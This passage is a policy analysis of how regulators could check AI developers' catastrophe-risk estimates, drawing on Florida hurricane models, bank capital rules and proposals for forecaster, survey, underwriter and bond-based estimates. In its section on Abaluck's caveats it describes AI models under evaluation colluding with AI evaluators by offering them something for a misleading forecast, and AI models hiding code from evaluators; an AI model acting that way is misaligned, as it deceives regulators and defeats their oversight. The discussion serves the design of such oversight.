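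Landfall counts are a fairer test than losses, but they take a long time to give a clear result. If we treat the 40 per cent as an increase in the number of storms, Florida's rate would rise from 0.6 a year to 0.84. Even five years without a Florida hurricane would favour the old rate by a factor of only 3.3. If the old rate were right, it would take nearly 80 years of Florida landfall data, on average, to favour it by a factor of 20. Data from the whole coast would shorten this, but almost certainly not to five years.

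Five years was too short to test RMS's five-year forecast properly, so the quiet seasons didn't show that RMS was wrong. But RMS was asking people to pay higher premiums based on that forecast. Clark (2009) draws a related distinction between estimating what could happen and predicting what will. Florida's decision seems reasonable on the evidence available in 2007, because the reviewers could check the long-term average against a century of records but could not check the experts' adjustment.

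The 2025 standards allow modellers to adjust for climate. Modellers must justify the adjustment from current scientific literature, and must generally show landfall rates with and without it. Anyone can then see how much of the estimate comes from the adjustment.

### Pressure in the opposite direction

RMS had a commercial incentive to forecast higher losses, because it sold its models to insurers, who could use them to justify higher premiums. According to Hays, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice blamed the change for increases of 25 per cent in Maine and at least 50 per cent on the Gulf Coast. That doesn't prove that RMS inflated its forecast, and there is some evidence against it. RMS's vice president for public policy noted that a publicly funded Florida model gave higher losses than any of its rivals, though he had an obvious interest in mentioning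 it.

An AI developer wants a low risk estimate, which is harder to challenge than a high one because quiet years seem to confirm it. By 2008, after only three seasons, Clark's firm could publish embarrassing comparisons because RMS had raised its rates. If RMS had cut them by 40 per cent instead, the same seasons would have seemed to prove it right. A regulator of AI therefore can't count on ordinary years to prompt criticism of a developer's low estimate.

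Premiums also give homeowners a reason to challenge estimates that are too high and insurers a reason to challenge estimates that are too low. Both groups have seats on the Commission. An AI developer's risk estimate doesn't change what the people a catastrophe would harm pay, so fewer of them are likely to read it.

### The same rule for an AI developer

An equivalent rule would require an AI developer to justify its precursor rate, each safeguard failure probability and the probability of harm separately, each with evidence about that quantity alone. The developer could not change one figure in response to a change in another.

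Suppose the developer in the biological-weapons example finds that dangerous requests have risen from 1,000 a year to 3,000. To keep its total at 0.0001, it lowers the probability that an answer leads to serious harm from one in 1,000 to one in 3,000. Both filings are coherent, and the developer has reported the precursor counts honestly. Under a rule like Florida's, the regulator would ask what the developer had learned about harm since last year. If it had learned nothing, the probability of harm would have to stay at one in 1,000, and the total would triple.

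The regulator can enforce this fairly easily by comparing successive filings and looking for figures that changed without new evidence. This is harder with a first filing, which has no earlier figures to compare against. A hurricane modeller that lets errors offset each other is usually trying to match known losses. An AI developer has no known losses to match, but it may have a risk limit to stay under, and it could choose all its figures to meet that limit before anyone else saw them.

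The regulator could also copy the form on which modellers report damage at several wind speeds. A developer would state how often its filter fails against a careless novice, a persistent novice and an expert, and testers would run the filter in the regulator's presence. That would stop the developer from quoting one average failure rate that mostly reflects easy cases. Florida's 1 per cent limit on unapproved changes would be harder to copy, since AI developers may update a filter far more often than modellers update a hurricane model.

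The regulator can use near misses to grade the stated failure rates of safeguards, just as moderate storms can be used to test hurricane models. Cybercrime also provides many moderate-sized attacks to test against, although it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to each.

The rule fails at the harm link for biological weapons. The equivalent of a category 1 hurricane would be an attack in which an AI model gave real help and only a few people were hurt. Such attacks would be rare, because in the example a dangerous answer gets past both safeguards only once in ten years. Even if small attacks were more common, they might provide little evidence about large ones. Engineers can extend a damage curve with some confidence because a roof faces the same kind of force at 110 mph as at 130. Nobody has a comparable theory relating an attack that injures five people to one that kills thousands.

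If a developer had to justify its harm figure separately, it could probably offer only expert opinion. Florida's reviewers would not accept expert opinion from RMS, but they could use the average since 1900 instead. An AI regulator has no such record, so it would have to accept the experts' figure or, like the NRC, supply its own.

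## Banks' credit risk models

Bank regulators let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, but the regulators supply some of the figures themselves. Like an AI developer, a bank gains from a low estimate. Supervisors can compare one of a bank's two main inputs with outcomes every year but can hardly check the other, so the banking record provides direct evidence on whether companies understate the numbers that are hard to check.

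### From two estimates to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks generally want to hold less of it because it costs them more than deposits do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for national regulators to adopt. Its internal ratings-based approach lets approved banks use their own estimates to calculate how much capital they need.

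The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the money that the bank would then lose, and the exposure is the amount owed at that point:

expected loss = PD × LGD × exposure

This is a short chain, in which the default is the precursor and LGD plays the part of the safeguard failure probability.

Interest payments should cover expected losses. Capital is for a very bad year, when many borrowers default together. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, give the formula for loans to companies, which amounts to

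capital = exposure × LGD × (bad-year PD − PD) × maturity adjustment

bad-year PD = N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R))

N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ is its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and the rules set its value for each PD. The 0.999 makes the bad year a one-in-a-thousand event, and the maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans.

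For example, a bank might make a $10 million loan with a maturity of 2.5 years, which the Basel Committee (2019) uses in its own illustrations. If the PD is 1 per cent and the LGD is 45 per cent, R is 0.19 and the bad-year PD is 14.0 per cent. The bank would then expect to lose 14.0 × 0.45 = 6.3 per cent of the loan in a bad year. Subtracting the ordinary expected loss of 0.45 per cent leaves about 5.9 per cent, and multiplying by the maturity adjustment of 1.26 gives a requirement of 7.4 per cent.

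| Estimate | PD | LGD | Expected loss | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 1% | 45% | $45,000 | $739,000 |
| PD halved | 0.5% | 45% | $22,500 | $557,000 |
| LGD halved | 1% | 22.5% | $22,500 | $369,000 |

Halving either the LGD or the PD halves the expected loss. Halving the LGD also halves the capital, but halving the PD cuts it by only a quarter, because the bad-year PD falls proportionally less, from 14.0 to 9.8 per cent. To halve its capital through the PD alone, the bank would have to state a PD of about 0.22 per cent, less than a quarter of the true figure.

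### Why LGD is harder to check

As with the developer's filter, it takes about 1,500 cases to show that a stated probability of default (PD) of 0.5 per cent is too low when the true rate is 1 per cent. Here, each case is a loan watched for a year. A large bank could have that many similar borrowers. Defaults aren't independent, though, so an accurate PD will look too low in a recession and too high in a boom. Supervisors therefore compare PDs with default rates averaged over many years.

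Those 1,500 loans would produce only about 15 defaults a year, and the bank may spend years collecting what it can from each. Even so, 15 defaults could reveal a large error in an LGD meant for ordinary times. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 15 has a standard error of nine points, so an LGD of 22.5 per cent would look doubtful if the true figure were 45 per cent.

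The rules require banks to estimate the loss in an economic downturn. Severe downturns may be a decade or more apart, and by the next one the bank may have changed its customers, its collateral and how it collects debts. Firestone and Rezende add that some banks have little experience of losses, because they sell loans before default or lend only to safe borrowers. The commercial databases that banks use to supplement their own data also contain relatively few defaulted loans.

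### Evidence that banks understate risk

German banks moved to the model-based approach in stages, so researchers could compare loans under the new rules with loans under the old ones. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, compares them using data on individual loans. One version of the paper reports that the default probabilities banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet lower capital requirements. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that they recognised the extra risk when setting the price.

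If the true probability of default on the $10 million loan were 2 per cent, the bank would be required to hold $919,000 of capital. If it stated 1 per cent, it would hold a fifth less than that.

The recession that began shortly after Germany introduced the approach in 2007 can't easily explain the low PDs by itself. A PD based on a long-run average would have been too low in those years even if the bank was honest, but *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which uses the German credit register, found no such error in the PDs for loans under the traditional approach, where the PD didn't affect the capital requirement. Banks may still have moved different kinds of loans to the new approach at different times, and their new models may have been poor.

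*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks share one loan to one company. This removed most differences between loans, since the company's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a whole portfolio, the paper put the difference in probability of default at up to one percentage point.

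A habitually optimistic bank might both hold little capital and expect few defaults. To account for this, Plosser and Santos used bank fixed effects, which remove each bank's permanent habits and leave the changes in its estimates as its capital changes. The pattern remained. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, also reports that the pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, as one would expect if those estimates reflected less of what the banks actually believed.

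A bank reports its value-at-risk, a trading loss that it should exceed on only about one day in a hundred, and each day's results test this figure. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks' losses exceeded the reported level substantially more often in the quarter after their equity fell. In the paper's first draft, from 2014, the estimate was three times as often after a fall of one standard deviation. Understatement was most frequent when risk across the financial system was high, and among banks with large trading operations.

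Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern even if banks weren't deliberately understating risk, by reducing banks' equity and making their models out of date at the same time. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of understating risk changes abruptly. They found further support for the view that banks were trying to save capital.

The value-at-risk result is evidence against expecting scoring alone to keep a company honest, because supervisors were already counting the breaches. Under the rules of the time, capital for trading risk was roughly the reported figure times a multiplier, which was 3 for up to four breaches in 250 trading days and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its value-at-risk by 10 per cent should expect 4.5 breaches a year instead of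 2.5. This raises its average multiplier from 3.05 to 3.26, but its capital still falls by about 4 per cent. A bank that reported half its true value-at-risk would need capital of at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the true figure, against 3 times for an honest bank with few breaches. The main deterrent was that the supervisor might intervene or withdraw permission to use the model.

In the payoff model's terms, the weight on the score was too small. An AI regulator that fined developers for bad precursor forecasts could make the same mistake by capping the fine at a low amount.

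BNP Paribas' *The regulatory framework* (2013) argued that the differences between banks' estimates largely reflect different business and supervisory practices, and are not a reason to conclude that the models lack integrity. BNP Paribas had an obvious interest in keeping its models. Its argument works well for comparisons between whole banks, whose customers differ, but less well for two banks' PDs on the same syndicated loan. It also doesn't explain why a bank's estimates would fall when its capital falls.

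### Did banks shade the input that is harder to check?

All three studies found that banks understated PDs and value-at-risk, which supervisors could compare with outcomes. This doesn't contradict the payoff model, because supervisors had to approve banks' LGD models, so banks couldn't choose any LGD they liked. With LGD partly fixed, the payoff model would predict that banks also understate PDs somewhat, and that banks with scarce capital do so more.

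Comparing how much banks disagree about each input is one way to find out whether LGD was worse. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data from more than 100 large banks, 32 of which also assessed common sets of borrowers. Most of the variation in average risk came from differences in what the banks owned. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky those borrowers were, in both PD and LGD. If the benchmark capital ratio was 10 per cent, the choice of estimates could move an outlier's reported ratio to 8 or 12 per cent. The Committee suggested that scarce data might be one reason for the disagreement, especially for LGDs on loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default.

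Firestone and Rezende compared the two inputs more directly. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve asked nine large American banks for their estimates on syndicated loans, and 659 of the loans had estimates from at least two banks. After removing effects specific to each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimates were from the median bank's. One bank's LGDs were 12.8 percentage points lower on average and another's were 17.4 points higher. With a median LGD of 40.7 per cent, the bank with the highest LGDs would need about twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest for the same loans.

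The European Banking Authority (EBA) compares banks' estimates every year. The table shows some of its latest results (EBA, 2026) beside those of the American study.

| Comparison | PD | LGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nine US banks: how many differed systematically from the median bank | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Nine US banks: typical gap between two banks on one loan, relative to the median estimate | 47% | 32% |
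| EU banks' company loans, 2024: standard deviation relative to the mean | 40% | 32% |
| EU banks, 2015 to 2024: trend in the spread | Down for several types of loan | No clear trend |

PD estimates vary more relative to their size than LGD estimates do, but banks lean more consistently in one direction on LGD. A consistent lean matters more for capital than a wide spread, because random errors on individual loans tend to cancel out across a portfolio. The trends also fit the idea that estimates of an input converge when people can check them. Among EU banks, the range containing nearly all average PDs for company loans narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points in a decade. The EBA thinks regulators' efforts to harmonise methods may explain this.

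A bank's estimates can lean high or low without dishonesty. Banks collect debts in different ways, so the true loss given default (LGD) of a single loan may depend on which bank made it. Firestone and Rezende point out that the rules define default more clearly than loss, and that rating agencies offer far more benchmarks for the probability of default (PD) than for LGD. They found almost no correlation between a bank's lean in PD and its lean in LGD, whereas a bank trying to lower its capital requirement might understate both. None of the nine banks yet had permission to use its estimates for its actual capital requirement, so they had less incentive to understate risk than they would later.

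For each extra percentage point of LGD that a bank assigned to a loan, its share of the loan tended to be 2.6 percentage points smaller. This is also consistent with sincere estimates, since a bank that expected to lose more on a loan would hold less of it. But the same pattern would appear if a bank had persuaded its supervisor to accept a low LGD and then bought more of the loans that needed little capital.

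European data can also be used to check the level of banks' estimates, mainly for PD. On average, PDs in 2024 were above the default rates of the previous ten years for every type of loan, the reverse of the German finding. But in several portfolios, national supervisors judged around 10 to 13 per cent of individual estimates to be unjustifiably low. The share judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5 per cent. The errors therefore more often reduced capital requirements than raised them, but the EBA doesn't give separate rates for PD and LGD.

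Banks also estimate PD and LGD for their accounts. For company loans under the advanced approach, in which banks estimate LGD themselves, the median bank's accounting figure was 81 per cent of its regulatory figure for both quantities. This gives no sign that banks understate LGD more than PD when they report to regulators. But the evidence is weak, because the regulatory figures include safety margins, and only the regulatory LGD has to allow for a downturn. A bank may also want low figures in its accounts, since they raise its reported profit.

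The EBA's *2022 Credit Risk Benchmarking Chart Pack* (2023) includes charts of LGD against observed loss rates, but losses in ordinary years can't test a figure meant for a severe downturn. A convincing study would follow LGDs into a downturn and test whether the banks shortest of capital had understated their losses most, but none of the studies discussed here does this. The evidence shows that banks understate risk when they are short of capital, but it doesn't settle whether they understate LGD more than PD. The closest support for that idea is Plosser and Santos's finding that banks with little capital understated risk more for opaque borrowers, where outsiders would find an estimate hardest to dispute.

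### Fixed values and floors

Under the foundation approach, the bank estimates the probability of default (PD) and the supervisor supplies the loss given default (LGD), an arrangement similar to the one at American nuclear plants. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets LGD at 40 per cent for ordinary unsecured loans to companies, 45 per cent for those to banks and other financial firms, and 75 per cent for loans that rank behind other debts. It also recognises some collateral, at set values.

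The Basel reforms of 2017 added limits to the advanced approach. A bank's PD for a company can't be below 0.05 per cent, and its LGD for an unsecured company loan can't be below 25 per cent. The reforms also removed internal models for shares and withdrew the advanced approach for loans to banks, other financial firms and large companies, which seldom default. With a PD of 0.05 per cent, 1,500 loans would produce less than one default a year on average, so a bank could hardly estimate LGD from its own experience.

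Finally, the output floor prevents a bank's total requirement from falling below 72.5 per cent of what it would be under the standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk of each type of loan. When the European Union (2024) put the reforms into law, it gave as a reason for the floor that internal models produce lower requirements on average than the standardised approach does for the same loans.

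Suppose a bank wants to halve the LGD on the $10 million loan. The standardised requirement for a company without a credit rating is generally 8 per cent of the loan, or $800,000.

| Rule | Capital |
|---|---|
| Bank's true LGD of 45% | $739,000 |
| Bank states 22.5%, with no limits | $369,000 |
| Input floor of 25% | $410,000 |
| Supervisor's fixed value of 40% | $656,000 |
| Output floor, if all the bank's loans are like this one | $580,000 |

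The input floor does little to limit understatement of LGD, because it is set far below a typical LGD. The output floor is more effective, and nobody has to decide which input is wrong. It also limits understatement of PD, or of PD and LGD together.

When a regulator fixes one input, banks may shade the other more, as happened in the payoff model. In all six types of lending for which the EBA gives both figures, the median PD was lower under the foundation approach than under the advanced one. For companies other than small businesses and the largest firms, it was 1.14 per cent against 1.73 per cent. Shading could explain the gap, but the two approaches cover different banks and borrowers, and the borrowers under the foundation approach may be safer. To find out whether banks are shading their PDs, a supervisor would have to compare each group's PDs with its own default rates.

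All these remedies make capital requirements less sensitive to real differences in risk. Suppose two unsecured loans are identical except that one would lose 20 per cent in a default and the other 60 per cent. With honest estimates, the bank would need $328,000 of capital for the first and $985,000 for the second, but with the loss estimate fixed at 40 per cent, it needs $656,000 for each. If the riskier loan pays more interest, the bank has a reason to make more loans like it. A bank whose capital requirement is set by the output floor faces a similar problem, because replacing a risky borrower with a safe one may not reduce the requirement.

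An AI regulator could copy the fixed value or the input floor fairly easily, with the same loss of sensitivity. The output floor would be harder to copy because it is set at 72.5 per cent of a standard estimate. Bank regulators can base that estimate on long records of losses by type of loan, but AI regulators would first have to agree on a simple formula for catastrophic risk.

### The rules in 2026

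The European Union began to apply the reforms in January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor until 2030. The EBA reports that lending under the foundation approach has risen materially since the change. Internal models of both kinds now cover less than half of EU banks' performing loans, though they still cover 58 per cent at the largest institutions. The EU has loosened one limit by lowering its floor on LGD for home loans from 10 to 5 per cent, even though the accounting figures suggest that many banks would go below 10 per cent if they could.

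The United States may go further and stop using banks' own estimates for this purpose. Orrick (2026) describes a proposal of 19 March under which the largest banks, including all those with at least $700 billion in assets, would calculate their requirements with standardised methods. It would abolish the advanced approaches that rely on internal models. An earlier American proposal would have kept some internal models and applied the 72.5 per cent floor to them, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The new rules aren't final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

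## Proposals that let outsiders supply the catastrophe estimate

A regulator that distrusts a developer's unscored catastrophe estimate can get an estimate from someone else. The NRC supplies one for nuclear plants, but no agency has comparable models of AI. Recent proposals would have AI forecasters, surveyed experts, underwriters or investors supply it. Most of these have no product to launch, so they lack the developer's reason to understate the risk, but they still need a reason to be accurate.

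Paying outsiders for accurate estimates can encourage them to understate the risk. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the employee is paid after the quarter, and only if the firm survives, the employee does best by answering zero. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty for stating a probability s is s² when the firm survives, which is smallest when s is zero. Lehmann points out that experts on global catastrophes are in the same position.

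### AI forecasters with inside access

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor build several forecasting programs, called evaluators, on top of leading AI models. The evaluators could read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. This would be a permanent version of the access that METR had for its assessment of Anthropic's research.

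Each evaluator would independently forecast the chance of dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months if development continued as planned. If the forecasts crossed a set threshold, the regulator would pause frontier development and people would audit its safety. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck prefers forecasts to tests of what a model can already do because a dangerous capability may appear before anyone measures it.

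A forecast of this kind has to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck lists five things it must specify:

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
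| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

Because the condition mentions safeguards, a regulator could use a pair of such forecasts to work out how often the safeguards would fail, which is the number developers have most freedom to choose. If an evaluator puts the risk at one in 1,000 without the enhanced safeguards and one in 5,000 with them, it is implying that the safeguards would fail to prevent one in five such disasters. The regulator could score at most one of the two forecasts, since OpenAI can't release the same model both with and without the safeguards.

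Using the forecasts to trigger a pause makes scoring harder still. Suppose the regulator pauses development whenever the forecast exceeds 1 per cent. A forecast of 5 per cent then stops the release, and because the forecast was conditional on release, nobody can score it. A forecast of 0.5 per cent lets the release go ahead, most likely without a catastrophe. After some years, the record of scored forecasts would consist almost entirely of low ones that seemed to be right.

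### What validation events can show

Because catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts against, Abaluck proposes that the evaluators also forecast "validation events", which happen often enough to score. His examples include the release dates of new models, unreleased models' benchmark results, security incidents short of disaster, and how much an AI model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person. Abaluck asks whether evaluators could predict such results for larger systems.

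He would test whether evaluators with inside information beat both public forecasts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting). Until the evaluators match the superforecasters, he would supplement the evaluators' forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters.

His evidence that AI models can forecast comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores predictions of real events. He compared the best models of 2025–26 with those of 2024, using models that had answered questions in both periods to adjust for differences in question difficulty. The 2025–26 models were more accurate (p = 0.013). They were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters.

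That comparison soon went out of date. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, about four months before the parity date it had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

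However, skill at ordinary questions may reveal little about the quality of catastrophe forecasts. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity's survival. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Those scores would therefore have given a regulator almost no help in deciding which group to believe about catastrophe.

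With only 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in skill. Abaluck's validation events are also more closely related to the danger than many tournament questions are. If an evaluator regularly predicts half as many security incidents as occur, the regulator has good reason to doubt the evaluator's catastrophe forecast too. Good scores are less informative, because two evaluators could agree on every incident and still differ a hundredfold on the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the difficulty as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

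An evaluator earns nothing from a launch, but the way the agency chooses evaluators could still favour low estimates of risk. If the agency scored catastrophe forecasts along with the evaluators' other forecasts and kept the best performers, each year without a catastrophe would favour the evaluators that had stated the lowest risk. The agency could avoid this by choosing evaluators only on their forecasts of validation events.

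### Abaluck's caveats

Abaluck's main worry about honesty is that the models under evaluation might collude with the evaluators, for instance by offering them something for a misleading forecast. He would use evaluators from varied origins, hide from developers which ones the agency had chosen, and trigger an alert at any sign of communication. The evaluators would run in secure environments with no outgoing connection and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. These restrictions would also stop one developer's model from passing on another's secrets. Varying the evaluators' origins may help less than it seems to, given evidence that different models increasingly make the same errors.

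A developer that can't change the forecast can still alter or conceal the records the evaluator reads. Abaluck proposes auditing those records and punishing deliberate concealment with penalties that range from fines to criminal liability and loss of permission to train models. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent AI models from hiding code from evaluators.

He also leaves the threshold open. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for action, but he thinks even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. Where the evaluators track several dangers, he suggests that the headline figure might be the highest individual probability. That could considerably understate the total risk. If five independent dangers each have a 2 per cent chance of occurring, the headline figure would be 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6 per cent.

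Finally, a high forecast shows that some action is needed but not which one. To choose, a regulator would need forecasts of how each possible rule would change the risk, and Abaluck expects those forecasts to depend heavily on the details of the rule.

### Government insurance priced by a survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent because a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. He would require developers of the largest models to buy cover from the government and pay a fee for each training run. The United States has long provided similar cover for nuclear plants, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so operators could not lower it after the design stage, however safely they ran the plant. Trout wants the fee for AI developers to vary with the risk.

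A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, and the government would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian truth serum.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011), an answer that half the respondents give scores well if respondents collectively predicted 25 per cent, and badly if they predicted 75 per cent.

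The score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share) + sum over answers of [actual share × ln(own prediction ÷ actual share)]

The first part, the information score, concerns only the answer the respondent chose. Its "predicted share" is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. The second part penalizes poor predictions of the shares and is zero for a perfect prediction.

Honesty is rewarded because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen signs of danger will expect more colleagues to have seen them than an expert who has seen none would. The first expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how common the worried answer is.

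Suppose a large survey offers two answers for the yearly chance of a disaster, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The probabilities below come from Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Before anyone looks at the evidence, there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI model is dangerous. If it is, 80 per cent of experts find evidence for the higher figure, and if it isn't, 10 per cent do. If the model is dangerous and everyone is honest, the scores are:

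| Answer | Share who give it | Their prediction for "one in 1,000" | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 80% | 76% | 0.208 | −0.004 | 0.204 |
| One in 10,000 | 20% | 34% | −0.370 | −0.448 | −0.818 |

An expert who has found evidence of danger should think it 95 per cent likely that the model is dangerous. At that probability, the expert's expected score is 0.08 for answering honestly and −0.38 for choosing the lower figure.

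The score depends only on the survey answers, so the government can pay as soon as the survey closes. A later catastrophe can't affect the payment, which avoids the problem of the bankrupt firm. But the serum rewards honest opinions, even mistaken ones. If all the experts wrongly believe that safeguards are strong, the government will pay them to report that belief.

### Few respondents with shared interests

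The proof that honest answers have the highest expected score requires a large number of respondents. Witkowski and Parkes show that with only three, a false answer can do better. On the assumptions above, an expert who has found evidence of danger expects to score −0.450 for an honest answer and 0.298 for a false one. With so few answers, the formula has to adjust the observed shares towards the middle to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Even when a colleague agrees that there is danger, the adjusted share is 67 per cent, below the predicted 76 per cent, so the honest answer counts as surprisingly rare.

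*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the number of respondents needed depends on what they believed before they saw the evidence, which the survey's organiser doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes offer a version that works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two possible answers. A regulator could use it to ask whether the risk is above one in 1,000, then whether it is above one in 10,000, and so on.

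Developers have another reason to answer dishonestly, because lower answers reduce the fee they pay. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is the average answer times that cost, and 100 people respond. With the honest answers in the table, the fee is $820 million. A developer that switches its answer from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 saves $9 million. To outweigh that saving, payments under the serum would have to be about $20 million per point. At that rate, an honest expert in the minority would owe the government $16 million.

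Trout suggests much larger payouts as one remedy, but also a cheaper one: ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Each developer's fee would then depend on its rivals' answers. Developers could all save money by agreeing to give low answers, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, since a higher answer would raise its competitors' fees. Trout also proposes making independent experts the vast majority of respondents, fining collusion heavily and rewarding people who report it.

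Collusion is tempting because it lowers the fee and the serum doesn't penalise it. If everyone answers one in 10,000 and predicts that everyone else will, the fee falls from $820 million to $100 million. The actual and predicted shares match, so every score is zero. Honest respondents do no better as a group, since the scores in a large survey always add up to zero.

Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method in which people played repeatedly for money. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. The game was unusually easy to manipulate, but a yearly survey of the same few developers would also give them chances to learn to coordinate. Adding other experts could dilute the developers' influence only if those experts were independent, and many of the people who know the most about frontier AI work for developers or used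 to.

There is little evidence that the serum works in practice. Lehmann's review covers more than 25 such methods and advises against using any of them in policy yet. In most tests, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. This often worked. In one study, people said they would give away 77 per cent of their earnings, but those who really had to pay gave 44 per cent. Those told that honest answers would earn the most said 47 per cent. A developer with a large fee at stake would presumably check whether honest answers really did earn the most.

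Another method in Lehmann's review, choice-matching, could link Trout's survey to Abaluck's validation events. Respondents answer an uncheckable question and a checkable one, such as how many security incidents will occur this year. They are paid partly for their own accuracy on the checkable question and partly for the accuracy of people who gave the same answer to the uncheckable one. An expert who expects many incidents would avoid the group that calls catastrophe unlikely, because they would expect that group's incident forecasts to be too low. The method requires respondents to believe that the two answers are correlated. In a Warsaw study that paired solar panels with reforestation, only 54 per cent thought that people willing to pay more for one would pay more for the other, and 25 per cent thought the opposite.

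### Underwriters and written scenarios

Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, already estimate losses from events that have never happened. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this to AI. An agency would write a detailed catastrophe scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreading it through the New York subway. Underwriters would then estimate its probability and cost, whereas insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate only the losses. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and write another scenario.

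The process could make a developer less likely to leave pathways out of its model, because people outside the company write the list. Carpenter and colleagues also want the writers and underwriters to work separately, so that a story's vividness doesn't raise its estimated probability.

They acknowledge that without a catastrophe there is "no reality check" on the underwriters. Their mathematical model allows for errors in the loss estimates but assumes that these average out to zero, which rules out a shared bias towards low figures. They count the cost of hiring underwriters but don't tie pay to accuracy, so a salaried underwriter would gain nothing from giving a low figure or a careful one. An insurer that sold AI cover might prefer a high published figure to help justify its premiums, unless it was competing for developers' business.

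### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting catastrophe bonds, which are used for natural disasters, to AI. Investors would pay into a separate legal entity that holds the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them yearly interest, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damage, so they would lose their own money if they judged the risk too low.

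The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so safer companies would pay less.

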